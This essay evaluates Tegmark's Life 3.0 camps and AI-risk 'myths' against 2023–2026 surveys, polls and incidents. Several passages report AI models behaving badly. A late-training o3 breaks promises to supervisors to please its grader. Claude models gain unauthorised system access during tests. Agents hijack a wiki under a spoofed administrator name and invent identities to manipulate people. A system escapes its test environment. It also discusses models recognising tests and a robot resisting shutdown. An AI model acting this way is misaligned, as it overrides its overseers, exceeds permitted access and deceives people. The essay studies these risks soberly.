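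*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a later, larger survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, and the 69-year gap suggests that few respondents had a settled forecast. The 13-year drop between surveys is more informative because it compares answers to the same question.

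Those researchers answered before the AI of 2026 existed. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

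In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. AI that speeds up AI research would make every later system arrive sooner, so this evidence bears on timelines more directly than a high score on most tests.

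Anyone who calls superintelligence by 2100 impossible now has to explain what will hold progress back for another 74 years. Calling it inevitable is still too strong, because progress could stall for technical reasons, governments could decide to stop short of it, or a war could destroy the chip factories.

Of Tegmark's corrections, his claim that most worriers expect superhuman AI to take decades is now the least accurate, because it no longer describes many of them. It was fair in 2017, when most people on record as worried did expect this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he no longer thought superhuman AI was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. His new guess, held without much confidence, was 5 to 20 years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take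 much longer.

Tegmark's advice to start safety research early assumed that researchers had decades. Someone who expects only a few years needs either much faster research or slower AI development. Amodei has called for a slowdown in model capabilities, according to ABC News, even as his company speeds up.

### Who worries, and how much

When Russell mentioned in his Puerto Rico talk that people thought only Luddites worried about AI, the audience laughed. The evidence against that idea is stronger now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that in May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on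 deep learning. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, did not sign, and he remains one of the best-known critics of such warnings.

It is harder to say how worried AI researchers are as a group. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, wrote that half of them give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording, so Tegmark's "half" is at the top of the range. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry may have been more likely to answer.

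Tegmark's home-insurance argument works at lower odds than that. Suppose a family owns a $400,000 house and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing it to fire in a given year. Their expected loss is $400 a year, so a premium of about that much is sensible. A small chance of catastrophe can likewise justify a modest budget for safety research, and Tegmark claimed no more than this. The argument gives much less support to halting AI development, because the premium would then include all the benefits that the halt delayed. Anyone who wants a halt has to argue that the danger is considerable, or that the loss would be so great that even a small chance of it outweighs the delay.

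The public is worried as well. In a September 2026 poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports this result and five surveys on general attitudes to AI, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

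A public poll can't show whether the danger is real, and people who say they are "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen are expressing only a weak view. The poll is better evidence against another misconception on Tegmark's list, that support for AI safety research is hugely controversial. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the source of the 73% figure, also found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and only 9% were against. Standards cost companies more than research does, so support for research alone is unlikely to be lower.

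The poll also points to a gap in the list, which is the deliberate misuse of AI. When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Tegmark's corrections are all about AI whose goals conflict with ours. An AI that obeys a terrorist has no such conflict with its user, so someone could accept every correction and still overlook the risk that worried more respondents. The institute's general page on AI does cover misuse, with autonomous weapons as its example.

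### Goals without malice

Tegmark complains about newspaper articles that illustrate warnings about AI with an armed robot, often with red eyes. He thinks they combine three mistakes, about consciousness, evil and robots. He is right that consciousness is irrelevant to some kinds of harm, since a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is hurt just as badly whether or not the car has experiences. But it does matter to Page's case for digital life.

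Tegmark uses an anthill to show that an AI could harm people without malice. People who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate ants, but they will flood an anthill if it is in the valley. A superintelligent AI could likewise harm people because they were in the way of something else. The comparison assumes that the AI would care as little about people as the builders care about ants, which is the point in dispute. Unlike ants, which had no part in making engineers, people train AI systems and can try to make them care. A lot therefore depends on whether training produces the goals that developers want.

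Tegmark's heat-seeking missile doesn't help with that, because it only rebuts the claim that machines can't have goals. The simplest explanation of the missile's path is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and it is dangerous to the person it is chasing whether or not it has a sense of purpose. But engineers chose that goal, while the anthill analogy requires a machine with a goal that its makers did not choose.

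*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence of something like this. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that aims to get high scores from the grader will act like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to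 a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, and the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. The later version's behaviour followed whatever it had learned about the grader, so by the standard Tegmark applies to the missile, it had a goal that nobody at OpenAI had set out to give it.

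The result is limited because the experiment used versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release, and the upward trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that varies with the situation rather than as one fixed purpose, and pleasing a grader is very different from taking over the world. But unlike the missile's goal, this one arose from training against the developers' wishes.

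Events outside the laboratory fit the same description. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. That error explains how the models got online, but not what they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This is very close to Tegmark's "competence, not malevolence". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one of the company's critics pointed out that it had also told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration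 rather than of misaligned goals, a position it later retreated from.

Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person. Tegmark could agree, but the incidents Moody describes still count against the idea that AI needs a robot body to cause trouble. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They made some of their edits under a copy of an administrator's name, with one Latin letter replaced by a near-identical Cyrillic one. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people.

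Deceiving people is one way of controlling them, but Tegmark has far greater control in mind when he compares humans with tigers. He argues that humans control tigers because they are smarter, not because they are stronger, so if people give up their position as the smartest beings on the planet, they might also give up control. But intelligence alone isn't enough, since an unarmed person in a cage with a tiger couldn't control it, however clever she was. Humans control tigers with fences, guns and zoos, which took many people many generations to develop. An AI would need something similar, such as money, computers and people willing to work for it. Tegmark expects that it could get them online, by outwitting financial markets or by paying and manipulating people. No AI has done this on a large scale, so the comparison supports his cautious conclusion that humans *might* lose control, but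 not a prediction that they will.

### Whether AI turns out safe by default

If training can produce goals that nobody intended, why have current models not done more harm? Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

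Part of Anthropic's case is that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four lesser claims. In the two about experience with earlier models and about its alignment tests, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely", and in the two about training, only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. If each piece cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of 3, four independent pieces would cut them by a factor of $3^4 = 81$. If all four shared one flaw, such as models behaving better whenever they recognise a test, the true factor might be nearer 3. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that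 a model which aims to please graders may score well on alignment tests for that reason.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly lightweight, since it relied on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but asked for no redactions.

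This weakens the view that a good outcome is virtually guaranteed. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm loses that safeguard once it can, and AI companies are working hard to make their models more capable. The review doesn't show that later models will be dangerous, because alignment methods may improve as well. But somebody has to improve them, as the beneficial-AI movement has long argued.

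### Two objections

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and LeCun both think the whole worry rests on confusing intelligence with the desire for power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that humans have both intelligence and a taste for domination because both came from natural selection, a competitive process, and that a designed system need not have both. LeCun and the neuroscientist Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*. They wrote that AI never had to fight for survival, so it has no instinct to dominate.

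They are right about that instinct, and the anthill was meant to make the same point. The usual reply is that power is useful for almost any goal. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even without a survival instinct. LeCun answered him in a 2019 online debate that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without building in safeguards. That answer is fair where engineers write the goal themselves, but weaker where the goal emerges from training, as it seems to have done in o3. Even so, how far a machine would go depends on its goal. A robot fetching one cup of coffee has little to gain from seizing the electricity grid, and neither Russell's example nor the o3 experiment shows that trained systems will tend to acquire goals large enough to make power worth seeking.

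Pinker adds that an AI smart enough to transform the world would hardly misunderstand what people had asked for. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine takes an instruction absurdly literally. But the late version of o3 sometimes broke its promise even when it understood what its developers wanted and acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with what the grader rewarded.

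Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more technical objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They break the standard argument into two premises:

1. AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal.

Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the argument's two premises. The first requires human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider whether one's goals are worth pursuing. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one already has. A machine that could reconsider its goals might well drop a monstrous one. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid, and if it keeps one meaning, they think at least one premise is false.

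Tegmark at least doesn't switch between the two senses of intelligence. He defines it as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which is the instrumental sense. The objection therefore doesn't affect his second premise, and has to challenge the first by showing that a system with purely instrumental intelligence couldn't escape human control. The abilities he mentions are making money, persuading people, inventing things and developing weapons, and none of them obviously requires a machine to question whether its goals are good. A machine that did question its goals might still keep them. Plenty of people have thought carefully about ethics and still behaved badly, and reflection wouldn't necessarily lead an AI to values that humans share.

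Müller and Cannon could reply that people could exploit an agent's inability to question its own goals. They may be right, but a chess program doesn't evaluate whether winning is worthwhile, and that doesn't make it any easier to beat. Müller and Cannon also accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, so they reject the argument that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe, but not the case for taking care.

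## How the framework has been used, and what critics say it leaves out

Tegmark's stages of life soon reached readers with no special interest in AI. Tucker (2018), in *Defining Life and Learning in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recommended *Life 3.0* to readers of *Education Week* as a short course in learning, unlike the one they might have had at a school of education. He used the first two stages to explain how much a creature gains from being able to learn during its lifetime. He repeated the comparison between DNA and synapses without questioning it, but his point about learning does not depend on it.

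Reviewers were more divided. Rose (2017), in his *Wall Street Journal* review *When Machines Run Amok*, called the book lucid and engaging but complained that Tegmark neither refuted nor championed most of its dozen or so futures, which made the exercise seem "divorced from reality". The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, treated the book as an example of the speculation about AI that he objects to, but found it pragmatic in many respects.

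Tegmark still uses the framework. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reports his interview with the physicist Keating, in which he described a species as something that can retain its complexity and copy itself. This is almost the same as his short definition of life. He said that AI can obviously copy itself, so people should see superintelligence as a new species and not merely as a tool. He added that robots might one day clear land and build factories to make more robots, which would close the hardware gap but is still a forecast.

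### Who drew the map

Tegmark leads the best-known organisation in one of the camps he describes, and the camp's name gives it an advantage. Hardly anyone wants AI to be harmful, so people outside the "beneficial-AI movement" have to begin by explaining that they don't want harmful AI either. The word "myth" also suggests that a question is settled. It suits the claim that machines can't have goals, but is less suited to the claim that machines can't control humans, which Tegmark argues against mainly with an analogy to tigers.

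In Tegmark's defence, he gave Page, Ng and Brooks room to make their cases, and one of the myths he lists, that superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable, is a mistake that people in his own camp can make. Rose complained that he took too few positions. His third camp also improves on the usual division into optimists and pessimists. In Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview with Tegmark, Torres pointed out that the people most worried about superintelligence also think a friendly one could be incredibly good for the world. The usual division would have to count them as both optimists and pessimists. The bias is therefore mostly in the names, which a reader can replace without changing the diagram.

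Writing in New Left Review in 2018, Leonardo Impett also questioned who belonged to the movement. He described it as largely a milieu of physicists and cosmologists, with some wealthy industrialists, and rejected the idea that it grew out of machine-learning laboratories. The movement's membership matters because Tegmark took each school seriously because of its experts. Impett was right about the movement's origins, given who founded FLI and who paid for its first conference, but Hinton and Bengio have since joined those worried about AI.

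### Present harms and corporate power

Someone who studies hiring software that marks down women's CVs may have no opinion on when human-level AI will arrive or whether it will be good. If pressed, she might say that it is a long way off. The diagram would then place her with Ng among the techno-skeptics. But she wants regulators to restrain the companies selling AI, while Ng fears that worry about AI will slow its progress.

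Impett thought this kind of omission ran through the whole book. He said it had more detail about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, "never mind the role these systems play in global capitalism". Grba makes the narrower complaint that Tegmark, who admits that human goals conflict, avoids the obvious next step of discussing present inequalities of power.

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sort people differently from Tegmark, by what they fear and whose interests their fears serve. Their "doomsayers", such as Hinton and Bengio, fear extinction. Their "reformers" work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased policing and badly paid, traumatic work by contractors in Kenya. Their "warriors" talk about national security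 and competition with China, some sincerely and some for money. Schneier and Sanders see the debate as partly a contest over power and propose a publicly run AI project to compete with AI companies.

Unlike Tegmark's diagram, this sorting includes the researcher who studies hiring software, as well as the defence contractors and officials. But Brooks and Sutton do not clearly fit into it. It is also no more neutral than Tegmark's, since its creators say they agree with the reformers, and "doomsayer" is about as unflattering as "Luddite".

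Tegmark's best reply is that his diagram covers only the dispute about human-level AI, and that he discusses other problems elsewhere in the book. Rose's review mentions the book's treatment of unemployment and cheap autonomous weapons. In the Vice interview, Tegmark also asked whose goals an AI should adopt, giving Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and ISIS as examples, and said that computer scientists shouldn't decide this alone. The reply is fair to the book but doesn't fully answer the criticism of the diagram. Tegmark called the subject "the most important conversation of our time", and readers take a chart of the people in that conversation as a guide to whom they should listen to.

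Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction distracts people from work on present problems. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing then. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of the apocalypse was a convenient way to avoid discussing what their products already did.

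The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the charge of distraction assumes a fixed supply of attention, when the supply can grow. If present harms get 60 of 100 news stories about AI's dangers, and alarm about extinction doubles the total to 200, present harms would get 80 stories even if their share fell to 40%.

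Häggström cites two preliminary studies. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after two widely reported open letters about extreme risks. In the other, an experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of tackling the problems that AI ethicists work on. The first is weak evidence because ChatGPT was making every question about AI more prominent that year, and Häggström accepts that it can't establish a cause. The experiment is better evidence of causation, but it measured opinions, not budgets. Together, the studies make it hard to be confident that AI safety takes attention and resources away from AI ethics.

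Häggström also found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He says his sympathies are with the safety camp, so a sceptical reader may want to check this finding. He thinks the quarrel depends largely on whether the existential risk is real, since a "ghost story", as one critic calls it, would deserve no money. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget if both camps' problems are real.

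The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since taken up part of the critics' agenda. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) opposes giant AI companies that become near-monopolies and announces up to $5 million in grants for projects on concentrated power. Tegmark's diagram still has no way to show whether someone holds these views.

### Whether utopians and worriers share an ideology

Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the utopians and many of the worriers belong together. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of overlapping movements, which Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, lists as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look forward to technology that transforms human beings or spreads them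 through space, and the last three have supplied much of the thinking about AI risk. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to eugenics, and Maréchal calls it a cult. If these critics are right, the positions Page and Musk argued in Napa both came from the same group of movements.

This criticism has some merit. Tegmark devotes a chapter to settling the cosmos, with Dyson spheres (structures that would surround a star and collect its energy) and laser-driven sails, and he told Vice that life could flourish for billions of years across hundreds of billions of galaxies. Page wanted digital life to spread in much the same way.

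Grba also raises an ethical objection, describing a "techno-utopian complex" that includes strong longtermism, the view that people should above all do what is best for the very distant future. Because so many people could live in that future, this view can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of securing $10^{16}$ future lives has an expected value of $10^{16} \times 10^{-9} = 10^7$ lives, so it would count for as much as saving ten million people today. Tegmark may find such numbers inspiring, but his argument for safety research doesn't depend on them, because anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has reason enough to worry about the people alive now.

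*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports two standard replies to the charge of shared ideology. One is that the charge treats distinct ideas as one, and the other is that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The second is stronger, because objectionable associations don't refute an argument about AI. For example, Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, dismissed one sceptic's case as "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" that missed the actual problems. Torres has since turned against the movement, but that doesn't affect whether the sceptic's arguments were confused.

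The worriers have also become much more varied. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the signers included Steve Bannon, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, none of whom would usually be called a transhumanist.

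The two camps both believe that superintelligence is possible and would matter enormously. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi divided the debate on that point, between those who believe in "true AI" and those who, like him, find it utterly implausible. His division puts Page and Russell on the same side. It may be more useful for someone deciding whether the subject deserves attention at all.

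### Views that fit no camp

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, rejected both the utopian and the catastrophic picture in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to be transformative as electricity was, with its effects spread over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new methods and people keep control of how they use them. Their argument resembles Brooks's about time scales, but it doesn't depend on human-level AI being centuries away. They also think society should prepare for AI's risks by becoming more resilient. The diagram is about when human-level AI will arrive, but they think its arrival matters less than what people do with it afterwards.

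Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, is even harder to place. In Antikythera's *No Perfect Heroes or Villains*, an interlude from one of his books, he writes that he used to sound like the grumpy pessimist in Silicon Valley and now sounds like the optimist, largely because the mood around him changed. He accepts that some futures could involve human extinction. But he sees modern humanity as a symbiosis of biology and technology, so he thinks it is incoherent to say either that people control technology or that technology controls people. In his view, the diagram's second question, whether AI will be good for humanity, treats AI and humanity as separate when they are already partly one.

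Any simple diagram of the debate will leave some people out, and Tegmark can reply that he meant his only as a rough guide. That defence is reasonable for a diagram in a popular book, but it is weaker when people use the diagram to predict opinions on policy, because people who expect advanced AI at the same time can want opposite policies.

Bristow and colleagues worry about how such labels affect the people they are applied to. Political scientists use the term "ideological sorting" for opinions collecting into mutually exclusive groups, and they regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict. When few people hold a mixture of views, each side can stereotype the other more easily and has fewer members whom the other side will trust. Bristow and colleagues apply this to the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, and they list a good deal of common ground between the two, including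 support for many of the same policies and a belief that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously.

Their warning draws on research into other conflicts, and they don't show that naming the AI camps made anyone more hostile. They also had to describe both stereotypes before debunking them, and they advise readers short of time to skip that part. Tegmark could say he had the same purpose, since he hoped people who understood the camps would stop talking past one another. His 2015 conference probably did more to achieve this than any diagram could, because it brought Sutton and Yudkowsky together at the same hotel. The next time he sorted people into groups, he was less conciliatory.

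### The split over building superintelligence

In 2015 Russell and Tegmark wrote that the movement did not aim to slow down AI research. The Future of Life Institute's early *AI faq* treated it as unknown whether AI would turn out more like the internet or nuclear technology. The institute's later demands are very different.

| Date | What FLI wanted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Safety research alongside AI research | No halt |
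| March 2023 | A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| May 2024 | A pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium on superintelligence | For the moratorium, at least 15 years, and until there are safety guarantees and global consent |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |

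The 2023 letter was the sharpest break, because it asked laboratories to stop work they were already doing. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page lists 31,810 signatories for it. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is narrower, since it would leave most AI development alone. However, its prohibition would last until its supporters' conditions were met, rather than expiring after six months as the letter's pause would have.

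Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well, but not the second, under which a system that every scientist considered safe would still be illegal if the public didn't want it. Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from a poll, released with the statement, in which only 5% supported the present unregulated development of AI. Someone can oppose unregulated development and still want superintelligence. In the same poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is much better support for the statement.

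On 22 October 2025, the day FLI launched the statement, Tegmark published *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the forum LessWrong. He divided people who care about AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members typically argue that somebody will build it anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B doesn't want to race, because superintelligence might be uncontrollable, drive humans to extinction or make tyranny permanent. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, and Camp B binding standards like those for medicines.

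The 2017 diagram can't show this division because it leaves out the question on which the camps differ, whether anyone should build superintelligence yet. Members of both camps can believe that superintelligence may come soon and that a good outcome will take work, so both would have belonged to the beneficial-AI movement. Camp A's reasoning is close to Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable, although Camp A's members hope to stay in charge.

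Tegmark's evidence for the split was that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while none of the heads of the leading American AI companies accepted his invitation to sign the new one. He acknowledged that a person's employer doesn't determine their camp. Someone at a top company had told Tegmark he would have signed if he hadn't feared the professional consequences.

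Several readers objected to the title, which they thought encouraged people to pick a team. One described a position that fits neither camp, which is to work for global coordination, prepare for a world that rushes ahead anyway, and not expect a fairly responsible developer to stop alone. Another, apparently from OpenAI, refused to sign because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and a prohibition might drive development into secrecy. Tegmark answered complaints about vagueness by saying that legislators can settle the wording once there is the political will for a ban, as they did with child pornography, but this doesn't address the concern about secrecy. A supporter of the post replied that the two groups were trying to do incompatible things, and that an alliance that hid this was no use to anyone.

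The supporter had a point, but the camps are already less tidy than they looked. Three of the industry's most prominent executives have called for a slowdown, which sounds like Camp B, while their companies continue developing AI. Views on regulation don't divide exactly by camp either. When Tegmark debated the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in October 2026, they disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error. But Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that they agreed corporate self-regulation won't work.

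### Has Tegmark become a Luddite?

In 2017 Tegmark told Vice that stopping technology was unrealistic and "a suicide recipe", because without better technology an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe out humanity. He now leads an organisation that wants to stop one technology, so it is fair to ask how close he is to the Luddites, whom his caption described as people who are convinced of a bad outcome and oppose AI.

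Tegmark would say that his position is far from hostile to AI. In a LessWrong post, he welcomed powerful AI tools under human control, to do science, cure diseases and raise productivity, and even to seek economic or military dominance for those who want it. He compared a prohibition on superintelligence to the rule that a company can't sell a medicine before it has passed clinical trials, which nobody regards as hostility to medicine. In 2017, he similarly called his approach "safety engineering" and gave the example of NASA, which got astronauts to the Moon by working out in advance everything that could go wrong. He has also spoken warmly of superintelligence, provided that people can control it, saying in an interview quoted by MIT News that it could be "the greatest empowerment moment in human history".

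Tegmark still thinks the future could go very well, so he hasn't joined the Luddites in their view of the outcome, but he has changed his mind about what to do. In 2015 he wanted safety research to keep pace with AI, and now he wants to delay superintelligence until that research catches up. The diagram doesn't show this change because it defines Luddites by both a belief about the outcome and a policy, and a person can adopt some of the policy without the belief.

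Tegmark's position is harder to defend than the comparison with medicine suggests, for two reasons. He concedes that it is controversial whether anyone can ever meet the safety standard, and if nobody can, a conditional ban becomes permanent. It is also hard to separate tools from superintelligence, because companies are trying to develop the same general-purpose models that help scientists today into superintelligence. A regulator would have to draw the line partway along a single path of development.

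The historical Luddites, who were weavers and stockingers in the 1810s, might have recognised the problem. They broke particular machines that employers were using to drive down wages and the quality of cloth, but often left others alone, because they didn't object to machinery as such. In that respect Tegmark is closer to them than to the people he calls Luddites.
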